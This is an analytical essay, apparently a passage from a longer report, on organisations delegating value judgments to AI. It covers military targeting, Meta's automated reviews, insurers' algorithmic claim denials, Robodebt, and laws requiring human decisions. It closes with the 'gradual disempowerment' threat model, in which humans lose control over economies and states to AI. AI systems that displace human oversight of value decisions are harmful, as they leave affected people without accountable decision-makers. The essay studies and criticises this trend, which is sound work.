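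It is also hard to blame the rush on faster decisions by Iran, because the building had been there for years and would still have been there the next day. Hitting many sites at once brings surprise, and the first day's strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. But the attackers would have lost little of that surprise by leaving out a building with an outdated file.

After the strike, Palantir added tools to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target, and the tools have reportedly found some anomalies. Software could run this factual check on all 1,000 targets without delaying the rest of the work. Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely get such features because they rarely ask for them. He thinks whether anyone checks the result afterwards matters more than whether a human or a machine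 decides.

Congress's Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission held a hearing on 16 September, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). Witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions that AI helps to make (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The Pentagon could do much to address this worry about approval in name only by publishing how long reviewers spent on each target and how many targets they rejected.

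### Whether faster targeting wins

American officers often describe combat using Air Force colonel John Boyd's "OODA loop", in which each side observes, orients itself, decides and acts, and the side that finishes first has an advantage. As AI shortens the other steps, the human decision takes up a larger share of the total time, so an adversary that skips it gains a larger relative speed advantage, as Amdahl's law implies, and could act first every time.

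The Iran war provides some support. Cooper said AI had cut processes from hours or days to seconds. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads Air Force Special Operations Command, said threat intelligence now reached cockpits in two or three seconds instead of 20 or 30 minutes, which made crews safer. But a missile warning is factual information, so sending it faster doesn't take a value judgment away from anyone.

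Saving time on factual work can even leave more time for judgment when the deadline depends on the target. Suppose a missile launcher will stay in place for 40 minutes. If intelligence takes 25 minutes to reach the commander and a weapon takes ten to arrive, the commander has five minutes to decide. If AI delivers the intelligence in seconds, the commander has almost 30. But if the enemy moves the launcher after 12 minutes, the commander has only two, even with AI. The argument from competition is strongest for targets that move this quickly and weakest for fixed targets like the compound in Minab. In the Iran war, the planners seem to have used much of the time AI saved to hit more targets.

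The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days, and Cooper says it achieved its military objectives by reducing Iran's ability to project power. But by July he had reportedly told the White House that the target list was mostly exhausted. In late November, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region, and the Strait of Hormuz was effectively under blockade. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory.

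Feldstein's criticism fits the outcome, since much faster targeting failed to produce a decisive victory over a weaker opponent. But it doesn't refute premise 3, because nobody can observe how a slower American campaign would have gone, and Iran was not the kind of high-speed rival that worries Hegseth.

Summers thinks that restraint is a military advantage because it holds alliances together and keeps voters behind a war. The Minab strike did hurt the United States politically. A UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed war crimes there and in a second strike, a finding the White House dismissed. Iran has used the controversy over AI to argue that the war is illegal. Public support for the war has fallen sharply, but its length and the disruption to oil shipments also gave voters reasons to turn against it. None of this shows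 that the United States lost an ally or a battle because of the strike, so Summers's claim rests mainly on the longer history of Western alliances.

He also concedes that no military can keep its present form of oversight while using AI at this speed, and he wants governments to redesign that oversight. Besides the AI "red team" that challenges each recommendation, he suggests systems that find relevant precedents and warn commanders about issues that could divide a coalition. He acknowledges that questioning the AI's reasoning may use up the time the AI saves. He insists that reviewers must be able to reconstruct the reasoning later. Reviewers of a mistaken American strike in Kabul in 2021 could establish what the analysts had seen and assumed, but they could not do this for a target picked by an AI system whose reasoning nobody can follow.

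Redesigned oversight would let a military act quickly without delegating its value judgments, contrary to premise 4. Armed forces could test this claim in exercises by hiding a lawful but politically disastrous target among hundreds of routine ones and recording how often commanders notice it with and without the new tools.

### What rivals have delegated

Summers gives no example of an adversary of the West handing a decision to AI. Hegseth's strategy mentions adversaries without naming any, and describes the United States as ahead of them. The Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race* lists China among the powers that are rapidly integrating AI into their military planning. That doesn't establish who makes China's value judgments, since the United States has also integrated AI rapidly and insists that people still decide.

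The claim that China's forces will stop waiting for human approval is therefore an inference from what they would gain by doing so. It could be right, since China would have reasons to keep such a change secret. But American planners could also overestimate the threat because of that secrecy, and in a stag hunt their suspicion could be enough to make them delegate approval to AI.

The war in Ukraine provides better evidence because both sides are under extreme pressure. Both are rapidly deploying drones and interceptors that use AI. Yet Air Force Times reports that Ukrainian drone companies worry about the risk of hitting civilians. Matviyuk, one of the Ukrainians it quotes, says automatic targeting can capture less than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. So competition has not forced these companies to trust the software with every target, even in a war for national survival.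 But their doubts are largely about accuracy. If better software recognises camouflaged targets and tells civilians from soldiers, the case for keeping people involved would have to rest on values instead.

States may also delegate to make a threat more credible. The Lowy Institute's article describes a thought experiment by Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, in which the American ships blockading Cuba in 1962 carry autonomous weapons that fire at any Soviet ship crossing the line. If Moscow believed this, it would know that only its own captains could prevent a war, and its ships might turn back. But Moscow might also suspect a bluff, and the weapons might fire by accident. Here the advantage comes from giving up the chance to reconsider, so faster human deliberation would not remove the temptation to delegate.

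### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, explains that under the January 2023 version, a person must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war. The weapon may then operate autonomously, without a person approving every strike. The person makes the value judgment before the engagement, as with air defences, and its quality depends on how well they foresee what the weapon will encounter.

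Senior officials must also approve such a weapon before the military fields it. The Deputy Secretary of Defense may waive this review in cases of "urgent military need", according to another briefing from the Congressional Research Service (2026). An official who believes that the country is in a race could easily find the need urgent. The law requires the Pentagon to tell Congress within 30 days about changes to the directive, and the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, added a requirement to notify Congress of waivers. Congress can then object, but notification alone does not stop a waiver.

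President Trump ordered an update of the directive in a national security memorandum on 5 June 2026. *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (DefenseScoop, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had 90 days, which put the deadline in early September. A week after the order, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth to ask what would protect American and allied troops if the new version shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to use human judgment. The revised text, if the Pentagon has finished it, will be better evidence on premise 5 than the 2023 version because it will show whether a rule written before the race stays in place during it.

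Some legislators want to make the rule harder to change. A Senate panel approved a bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and define the phrase, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. A system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. Operators would have to be able to supervise it, stop it and take manual control, though these powers are useful only if they have time to use them.

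Even a strict version of the directive would leave a large gap, because it regulates weapons and not systems like Maven, which recommend targets to people. Congress has not legislated on the department's use of AI models or their reliability, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. A commander who approves Maven's recommendations without reading them may exercise less judgment than one who deploys an autonomous weapon after careful thought, yet the directive requires special review only for the weapon.

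The number of autonomous weapons will probably grow. On 30 September Hegseth ordered preparations for an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027, and the Army wants to field autonomous artillery, combat vehicles and other systems faster by fiscal year 2028, according to The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Congressional support for the command is uncertain, according to the title of Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

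### Anthropic and "any lawful use"

A company that supplies AI can also try to keep some decisions with people. Hegseth's January strategy aims to prevent this by calling for models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. It also gives the department 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Anthropic insisted on some limits on the military's use of Claude. The dispute went to court, and Hegseth called the company's chief executive an "ideological lunatic".

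Under a contract for any lawful use, the supplier accepts the RAF's "Could we?" as the only limit and leaves "Should we?" to the military. Lyngaas reports that the law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions and their consequences but does not explicitly restrict where in the kill chain they may use AI. A military could therefore delegate many value judgments to AI without breaking such a contract.

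The Pentagon has a reasonable case. A usage policy is also a value judgment, made by an unelected company, and a supplier that can forbid a use during a war has some control over how the country fights. But the developer may know best how its model fails, and a customer that has officially ranked slowness as riskier than imperfect alignment may not set careful limits of its own. Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, compared the Pentagon's approach to sprinting with scissors and told Lyngaas that this was the core of the fight with Anthropic.

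Hegseth's strategy also bans models whose "ideological 'tuning'" interferes with objectively truthful answers. That standard works for factual questions, such as whether a building is a school, but it can't determine how much risk to civilians a strike is worth. Officials could treat a model's recommendation of caution as ideological and its recommendation to attack as neutral, although both would involve a value judgment.

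The dispute shows how competition among suppliers can weaken a limit that one supplier wants to keep. On 1 May the Pentagon increased the number of companies authorised to provide frontier AI on its most highly classified networks from one to eight, according to Kane and Chaudhry. A sole supplier could hold up a project by refusing, but the Pentagon can now take the work to whichever company sets the fewest conditions. A company that insists on a limit therefore risks losing the contract without changing what the military does. Kane and Chaudhry add that the Pentagon has not expanded its evaluation facilities, workforce or legal staff to match.

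## Firms and public agencies: automated judgments and laws that require a person to decide

Companies and government agencies have reasons to let software make value judgments, such as launching products sooner or employing fewer reviewers, though they rarely face an enemy who will strike first if they hesitate. A saving creates competitive pressure only if rivals can use it to get ahead, so an organisation's reason for delegating matters for premise 4. Civilian cases also test premise 5, that neither law nor agreement stops delegation, because several laws already require a person to take part in certain decisions.

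### Meta's reviews of new products

Before Meta changes Facebook, Instagram or WhatsApp, it reviews whether the change could invade privacy, harm children or spread falsehoods. Until 2025 people did almost all of the reviews, and a change could not reach users until they approved it. Allyn and Bond (2025), in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*, reported for the American broadcaster NPR that the company planned to automate up to 90 per cent of these reviews. A product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an "instant decision" that lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team confirms it has met the requirements before launching. It can ask for a human review but no longer needs one by default.

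Meta disputes that software now makes value judgments such as how much risk to teenagers a popular feature may carry. Its deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta". He said that people write rules beforehand, for example on deleting data, and that software applies them and refers anything they don't cover to a person. Meta also told Allyn and Bond that it automates only low-risk decisions and audits the results. But internal documents showed that the company was considering automation for AI safety, risks to young people and violent content, where good rules are hard to write in advance.

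Some of the judgment seems to have moved to the product teams rather than to AI. The teams answer the questionnaire and in most cases choose whether to request a human review. Zvika Krieger, who was Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, said that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts, and Meta evaluates their teams partly on how quickly they launch products. This gives teams a reason to describe their features as routine.

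Allyn and Bond attribute the change partly to growing competition from TikTok, OpenAI and Snap. They also mention a wider retreat from restrictions on speech and Mark Zuckerberg's efforts to win President Trump's favour. Meta itself cites scale and consistency. Protti (2026), Meta's compliance chief, writes in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review at Meta* that the company conducts tens of thousands of reviews a year, and that experts often spent hours gathering information and completing forms before a review could begin. AI can complete the forms without making any value judgment, and he says this lets experts concentrate on new and high-impact cases.

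However, Meta dismissed more than 100 people from its risk team in October 2025, according to The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025). If automation removes 90 per cent of the reviews, each remaining review gets more attention than before only if Meta cuts its reviewers by less than 90 per cent.

Competition is a plausible cause, but there is little evidence for it. These accounts include no example of a product that lost to a rival because a reviewer took too long. One former employee called the change almost self-defeating, because outsiders who scrutinize each new product regularly find problems that Meta should have taken more seriously. Katie Harbath, who spent ten years on public policy at Facebook, thinks a company that wants both speed and quality has to use more AI, with people checking it.

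According to an internal announcement, decisions about products and data for users in the European Union would stay with Meta's headquarters in Ireland. The EU regulates online platforms more strictly than the United States does. Meta faces many of the same rivals in both places, so the separate arrangement for EU users counts against premise 5, although the announcement doesn't promise that a person in Ireland will consider each change. The American case shows that a duty to review may achieve little. Current and former employees said that an agreement with the Federal Trade Commission has required Meta to review products for privacy since 2012, but Meta evidently believes it can meet that duty with far fewer people.

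### Posts and advertisements

Meta has also been sending more requests for human review of posts and advertisements to language models, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Use LLMs For Majority Of Content, Ad Review* (2026). Báo Hà Tĩnh's *Rối loạn bên trong bộ phận kiểm duyệt nội dung của Meta* (2026) cites a Financial Times estimate that models had replaced people for about half of these requests by June. The share could exceed 90 per cent for some kinds of content by the end of the year.

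Meta said that in tests its newer systems made 13 per cent fewer errors than people on posts that break its rules. Employees told the Guardian that the systems struggle with nuance, especially in languages other than English, and often remove posts that should stay up. Both could be true, since an error rate usually counts a deleted joke and a deleted report of a massacre as one mistake each. Treating them as equal is a value judgment. The non-profit Repro Uncensored recorded 657 account removals in the first half of 2026, compared with 210 in all of 2025, though part of the increase may come from more people reporting removals to it.

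Meta's main motive seems to be cost. It has tried for years to moderate enormous numbers of posts cheaply, and in May it dismissed about 8,000 employees to offset other investments. Competition may still have an indirect effect, because Meta's heavy spending in the race to build AI puts pressure on the budget for the people who check what the AI does.

### Insurance claims denied in 1.2 seconds

In 2022, doctors at the American health insurer Cigna denied more than 300,000 requests for payment in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to internal documents that ProPublica reviewed. That is about 100 hours in total. At ten minutes per request, the reviews would have taken 50,000 hours, or about 150 doctors working full time for those two months.

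The system behind these denials, PxDx, is more than a decade old and much simpler than today's AI. Cigna lists the tests and procedures it accepts for each diagnosis, and software flags claims that don't match. Former employees said that doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening any patient's file, and one said that signing 50 took about ten seconds. Cigna called this description incorrect and said that the system speeds up payment for routine screenings and operates only after patients have received care. In court, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm."

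Checking whether a test is on a list is a factual task, but deciding whether an insurer should pay for a particular patient's test also requires judging how much likely benefit justifies the cost. A list settles that only for the cases its writers had in mind. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had persistent bone pain, and his own doctor ordered a $350 vitamin D test, which showed a deficiency. Cigna refused to pay, saying the test was not medically necessary. It refused again on appeal because he had no earlier record of a deficiency, although such a record would almost certainly have required an earlier test. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor reviewed his medical record and decided in his favour.

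Alan Muney, who led the system's development, told ProPublica that small claims had been cheaper to pay than to review. Processing a denial in the ordinary way could cost a few hundred dollars. In 2014 Cigna estimated that adding a nerve test to the list would produce 17,800 more denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. If each denial had needed a $200 review, Cigna would have lost money. The cost of human review had therefore protected patients with small claims, even though no doctor was reading their files, by making denials unprofitable. Cigna expected only 5 per cent of patients to appeal, so about 890 of the 17,800 denials would be reconsidered.

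Muney said he had built a similar system at UnitedHealthcare, and insurance executives said others existed in the industry. An insurer that reviewed every small claim by hand would have higher costs than these rivals and might have to charge higher premiums, so competition could help the practice spread. But an insurer with no competitors would also want to save $2.4 million. Muney and other former employees described the savings and did not mention losing customers to a faster insurer.

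### A forecast that may have become a limit

A newer case concerns nH Predict, a tool that compares a patient with a database of about six million others to forecast how many days of care the patient will need after leaving hospital. The estate of Gene Lokken and other plaintiffs are suing its owner, UnitedHealth. Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*.

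A forecast of 19 days is a factual prediction, but using it to decide when to stop paying requires a value judgment. HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, reports that naviHealth, the subsidiary that built the tool, set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1 per cent of the forecast, and that staff who missed the target risked discipline. On a 20-day stay, 1 per cent is less than five hours. If the report is right, even employees with plenty of time were not free to decide otherwise, so their approval could be nominal even when they were not overloaded.

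UnitedHealth's subsidiary Optum maintains that the tool supports care and that qualified physicians decide what is medically necessary, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*. The court has not yet ruled on that dispute. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for such care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The order also requires the company to produce documents about whether its developers meant the tool to replace physicians' decisions and how much money the company expected to save. Those documents may provide better evidence of motive than anything now public.

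Appeals have corrected only a small part of the problem. The plaintiffs allege that patients won about 90 per cent of appeals against these denials, but that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. Across all private Medicare insurers in 2023, patients appealed about 12 per cent of 3.2 million denials and won more than 80 per cent of those appeals. They did not appeal the other 2.8 million. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the share of wrong denials among the rest is likely to be lower than 80 per cent. Even if it were 20 per cent, about 560,000 denials would be wrong. Insurers could estimate the share by having independent doctors review a random sample of the denials that weren't appealed.

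These insurers could also afford to have a doctor carefully review every denial. They made nearly 50 million decisions on advance approval that year, and about 6 per cent were denials. Spending ten minutes on each denial would take about 530,000 hours, or roughly 300 full-time doctors for the whole country. Spending an hour on each would take about 1,800 doctors.

### Government rules, and an agency that restored a check

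Caputo points out that American agencies reported more than 3,600 uses of AI while the government was cutting its expert workforce. Some of these uses involve reviewing regulations. In July 2025 the Washington Post described a tool that the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency had built to examine about 200,000 federal regulations and identify those that no statute required. The department hoped to abolish half of all regulations. Whether a statute requires a rule is a legal question, but deciding whether to keep a useful rule that no statute requires takes a value judgment. Officials who abolish everything on the tool's list make that judgment for thousands of rules at once.

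In April 2025 the United Arab Emirates approved an office that would use AI to help write and revise laws, and expected it to make lawmaking up to 70 per cent faster. Using AI for drafting can shift a value judgment to the AI even if people approve the final text. A rule on lorry drivers' hours must contain a number, and an official who edits the wording but keeps the AI's number has let the AI decide how to trade safety against cost. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the official has formal authority and the AI has real authority. Competition explains little here, because the country's legislature faces no rival that will replace it for being slow, though governments may hope that faster lawmaking attracts investment.

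Australia's government removed a human check on welfare debts and later had to restore it. From 2015, its welfare agency tried to save public money by using software to look for people who had earned too much to qualify for benefits. The software spread a person's annual income evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits, would appear to have earned A$1,000 a fortnight while claiming. Staff had previously investigated such discrepancies, but under the new scheme, known as Robodebt, the recipient had to disprove the debt. Officials had made a value judgment about who should bear the burden of proof, and the software applied it to hundreds of thousands of people.

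In November 2019 the government stopped claiming debts on the basis of averaged income alone. Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court found in 2021 that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million. The government repaid the money and added A$112 million in a settlement. The cost of removing the check is easier to measure than the cost of restoring it, which consists of staff time and genuine overpayments that slower investigations never recover.

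### What three laws require

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on them. For example, a bank normally cannot let software alone refuse someone a loan. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the result.

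The word "solely" could have let a bank evade this rule by hiring someone to click on every refusal. To prevent this, guidance from European data protection authorities requires that human review be more than a token gesture and that the reviewer have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's automated score is itself a decision under Article 22 if lenders draw strongly on it. That year, an Amsterdam appeal court found that Uber had not shown that its staff played more than a symbolic part in blocking drivers' accounts for suspected fraud.

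Article 14 of the EU's AI Act regulates how developers build AI systems for "high-risk" uses, which include hiring, credit and access to public benefits. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, reject their output and stop them. Another article requires organisations that use the systems to choose overseers with suitable training and authority. For most systems, though, the Act doesn't require a person to consider each case. Its strictest rule applies to systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The Act therefore requires the most human attention for a factual question that AI could in principle settle.

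California's law is narrower and firmer. The law firm Proskauer (2024) explains that insurers may not use AI to "deny, delay or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues may make that decision. The California State Senate page on the bill, which its supporters call the Physicians Make Decisions Act, cites wrongful denials by algorithms as the reason for it. *California SB 1120* (California Legislature, 2024) also requires the criteria that insurers apply to be consistent with clinical principles. People can therefore settle many questions in advance, but a professional still has to apply the criteria before an insurer refuses care.

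All three laws are mainly about decisions that affect identifiable people. Meta's review of a new feature may affect millions of teenagers without deciding anything about any particular one, so Article 22 would probably not apply to it. Value judgments that affect the most people can therefore fall outside these laws.

### Requiring a decision and getting a signature

Even before SB 1120, California required a licensed professional to make these denials, and Cigna's doctors signed them. The lawsuit against Cigna is about whether signing is enough. In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected the company's argument that it was. He held that some of Cigna's plans, which promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, did not allow an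 algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He also reasoned that a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a request cannot even oversee the algorithm, let alone make the decision that state law reserves for a professional.

The ruling came early in the case, when the judge had to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations were true, and it was only a partial victory for them. Cigna's evidence showed that PxDx had not handled the claims of three of the plaintiffs, so those three could not challenge its use. The judge also dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits because the plaintiffs had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to the money, as Courthouse News reported. In October 2026, more than three years after they sued, the plaintiffs asked to represent a class of three million members, according to Hoff (2026), in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna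 Auto Denials Suit*. By then, the court had still not decided what Cigna's doctors did.

The case against UnitedHealth also rests on a promise in its insurance agreements, which said that "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions", according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025). Federal law overrode several of the plaintiffs' state-law claims, but the claim that the company broke this promise survived. An insurer could remove this protection by taking the sentence out of next year's contract.

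Courts can recognise the absence of deliberation more easily than its presence. An average of 1.2 seconds per case is strong evidence that nobody decided anything, but ten minutes would prove little, since a doctor could open the file without reading it. Lawmakers could still make real decisions possible by banning discipline for disagreeing with software, requiring reviewers to see the whole file, and having regulators recheck a random sample of decisions. They could also make companies keep the records that regulators need. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases each had cleared. The scorecard measured speed for managers, but a regulator could use the same numbers to find reviewers who never had time to think.

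These cases count against the strongest version of premise 5. Judges have been willing to examine whether the person who signed a decision actually reviewed it, and the threat of a class action with three million members gives other insurers a reason to slow down. But the Cigna denials came before SB 1120 took effect in January 2025, so that case tests the older provision. The case also began with journalists who obtained internal documents. Patients who receive an ordinary denial letter cannot tell how long a doctor spent on their claim.

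### When governments relax the rules

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it. Organisations may now use software alone to make significant decisions about people for most purposes. They must tell the person, listen to any objection and, on request, provide human intervention and a way to contest the decision. Tighter limits remain for sensitive information such as health data. The Act also treats a decision as solely automated if it lacks "meaningful human involvement", which makes it harder for organisations to pass off a decision as human when someone merely signed it.

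Under the new rule, a person often considers a case only after the software has decided it and somebody has complained. That may happen rarely. If 5 per cent of people contested a decision, as Cigna expected of its patients, the other 95 per cent of decisions would never involve a person. The government promoted the Act with an estimate that it would add £10 billion to the economy over ten years. With this figure, the government was arguing that the Act would bring growth and savings, not that British firms were losing to foreign ones because they had to wait for human decisions.

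The EU has postponed Article 14 along with the AI Act's other duties for high-risk systems. The duties will apply from December 2027 instead of August 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit, and from August 2028 instead of August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. When the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, it explained that the technical standards that companies needed to comply with the law were late, and that some countries had not appointed supervisory authorities. Those are good reasons for a delay even without foreign competition, but the Commission also presented the proposal as part of a programme to cut red tape and make European companies more competitive.

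Competitive pressure therefore probably affected the timing. But the stated reason for the delay was not that human oversight is too slow, and Article 14 stayed in the law, so the postponement is weak evidence for premise 5. If the standards are ready in 2027 and the EU postpones the duties again, the evidence will be much stronger.

### Why accurate software would still lack authority

Under administrative law, requiring a person to decide can be more than a formality even if an agency's software decides better than its staff. An agency has power because an elected legislature gave it a task and some discretion. When a statute leaves a trade-off open, some citizens will lose whichever way the agency decides, and expertise about the consequences does not give anyone the right to decide who should lose. In a democracy, that right depends on a chain of officials whom citizens and their representatives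 can question, overrule or remove.

Caputo explains why this chain weakens as government becomes more technical. Agencies need expertise to deal with complicated problems, but courts, legislators and voters then struggle to understand what the agencies are doing. He calls this the "capability-accountability trap", and it long predates AI. During deliberations over a famous 1984 air pollution case, Justice John Paul Stevens admitted, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." Democratic authority over value judgments can thus become a formality even when people make every decision.

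In June 2026 the Supreme Court tried to make responsibility clearer by ending the protection that had kept presidents from freely dismissing the heads of independent agencies. Voters can now more easily tell whom to blame, but a president has no time to weigh the trade-offs in thousands of rules. Caputo argues that the Court identified a real problem but made government less capable by the way it responded. He would use AI to help overseers find the assumptions and trade-offs in an agency's reasoning, so they can question it without matching the agency's expertise.

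The strongest objection to the democratic argument is that a legislature could vote to let AI make some of these choices. It already lets unelected officials make them, and it could withdraw permission from a model as it could from an official. The democratic argument therefore cannot rule out all delegation, but it does require that the legislature know what it has delegated and be able to take it back. That is hard if the legislature cannot tell when the decision-maker has changed. Meta reportedly used Google's Gemini for most of its content review, then told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. Two models may apply the same written rule differently to a borderline post. Caputo proposes that when an agency's new model in effect amends the rule it applies, the agency should have to go through a new legal process, as it would if it had rewritten the rule.

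That process would take time. The democratic argument gives a reason to accept the delay, and an agency setting an air quality limit can usually wait. A company that must approve a product before its rival launches one may find the same delay expensive, and voters never authorised its managers to decide how much risk teenagers should bear.

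## How delegated value judgments could lead to gradual disempowerment

An insurer whose doctors sign denials without reading them has given up some of its own judgment, but patients, journalists and judges can still challenge it. Such losses can also be reversed, as when Australia's government dropped Robodebt's averaging method after four years. Gradual disempowerment would require losses of human judgment to spread through the economy, culture and states until nobody could reverse them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this could happen even if AI improves only step by step and no AI system ever tries to seize power.

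### Six claims about why societies serve people

Their argument has six claims:

1. Economies, states and cultures currently give people much of what they want, but nothing guarantees that this will continue.
2. People influence these systems explicitly, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems cannot run without human work and thought.
3. If AI does the work and the thinking, both kinds of influence weaken.
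4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
6. If they all drift away from human interests together, people could lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps even to survive.

Much of the argument rests on implicit influence. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, so a government that needs soldiers has a reason not to give that order. A government that depends on taxes has a reason to keep its citizens educated and productive. "Rentier states", which rely largely on income such as oil revenue, can be less accountable to their citizens. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 per cent of GDP and payments for labour are about 60 per cent, so firms mostly sell to people who earned their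 money by working. These checks don't depend on laws, so they could disappear without any legal change.

People might not feel the loss of influence at first. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people decide a shrinking share of what happens, though they may grow richer. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs, for instance because AI outbids them for land and energy.

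### How one loss makes the next harder to resist

Kulveit and colleagues expect AI eventually to make better and faster decisions than managers about investments, suppliers and the use of resources. A firm that kept strict human oversight would then fall behind, perhaps until it could no longer compete. States would put the same pressure on one another in defence, economic planning and diplomacy. This extends premise 4, that actors delegate or lose to rivals that do, from particular contests to most of the economy and government. As in the two-rival game, the argument holds only where the benefit of speed outweighs the harm from bad judgments, and the paper does not measure how often it does. Cigna and the designers of Robodebt removed human checks mainly to save money, and there is little sign that rivals forced them to.

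The paper also explains how early losses of human influence could weaken resistance to later ones. Suppose a law requires a doctor to decide every denial of care. Insurers that have automated the rest of their work would profit from the law's repeal and can spend some of the savings from automation on lobbying. They also employ fewer doctors who might object. Legislators may ask an AI system to assess the repeal, and voters may read about it in AI-written articles. Nobody in this example breaks the law or sets out to reduce human influence.

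Kulveit and colleagues add that limiting AI often means giving up something valuable, and the more people give up, the more they gain by evading the limits. A duty to review Cigna's nerve-test claims individually would have put up to $2.4 million a year at stake, giving the company a strong reason to look for a loophole. A country that enforced the duty might fall behind others, and the most powerful economies could be those whose people have the least influence.

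Using one institution to repair another can also backfire. If AI replaced most workers, a government could tax the profits and pay everyone an income. Citizens would then depend for their living on a state that no longer needed their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues therefore regard limits on AI mostly as stopgaps, and say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

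### Losing work and losing judgment about ends

A government ministry could lose human work without losing human judgment about its goals if it automated every job but elected politicians still deliberated about its priorities and set them. It could also lose that judgment while keeping all its employees, if they carried out priorities that an AI system chose. The mechanisms in *Gradual Disempowerment* differ in how much they depend on each loss.

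| Mechanism | Must AI replace human work? | Must AI replace human judgment about ends? |
|---|---|---|
| People earn less, so their spending steers the economy less | Yes | No |
| States stop depending on citizens' taxes | Yes | No |
| Strikes lose their force | Yes | No |
| AI sets firms' priorities | Only some managers' work | Yes |
| Politicians adopt whatever AI recommends | Only some advisers' work | Yes |
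| No soldier or official is there to refuse an order | Yes | Yes |
| AI-made culture changes what people value | Partly | No, but people judge by altered values |

Keeping people in charge of value questions would therefore address only part of the argument. Wages and tax revenue from workers could still disappear even if a country's parliament carefully debated every trade-off. AI could also take over judgments about which goals to pursue while most people still had jobs.

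The ability of soldiers and officials to refuse an order is especially relevant to proposals that give AI only the factual work, because people may find reasons to refuse while doing that work. Before Robodebt automated the calculation of welfare debts in Australia, staff investigated each discrepancy in a person's income, which gave them a chance to notice that a debt made no sense or that pursuing it would be cruel. Automating the calculation removes that chance. Nobody had listed the small decisions about whether to question or pursue a debt as value judgments, so a rule reserving value judgments for people could easily miss them.

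### How the ability to deliberate could wither

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes a theory of how institutions lose their judgment. In its scenario, set around 2049, governments use AI to allocate resources. The AI favours visible crises over slow, structural problems, and human deliberation seems too slow by comparison, so institutions bypass it. Their experts then get less practice or move to emergency work, so the institutions deliberate less well, which makes the next bypass easier to justify. Eventually officials keep their formal authority but can no longer contest the AI's recommendations, and the AI goes on applying values that people held decades earlier.

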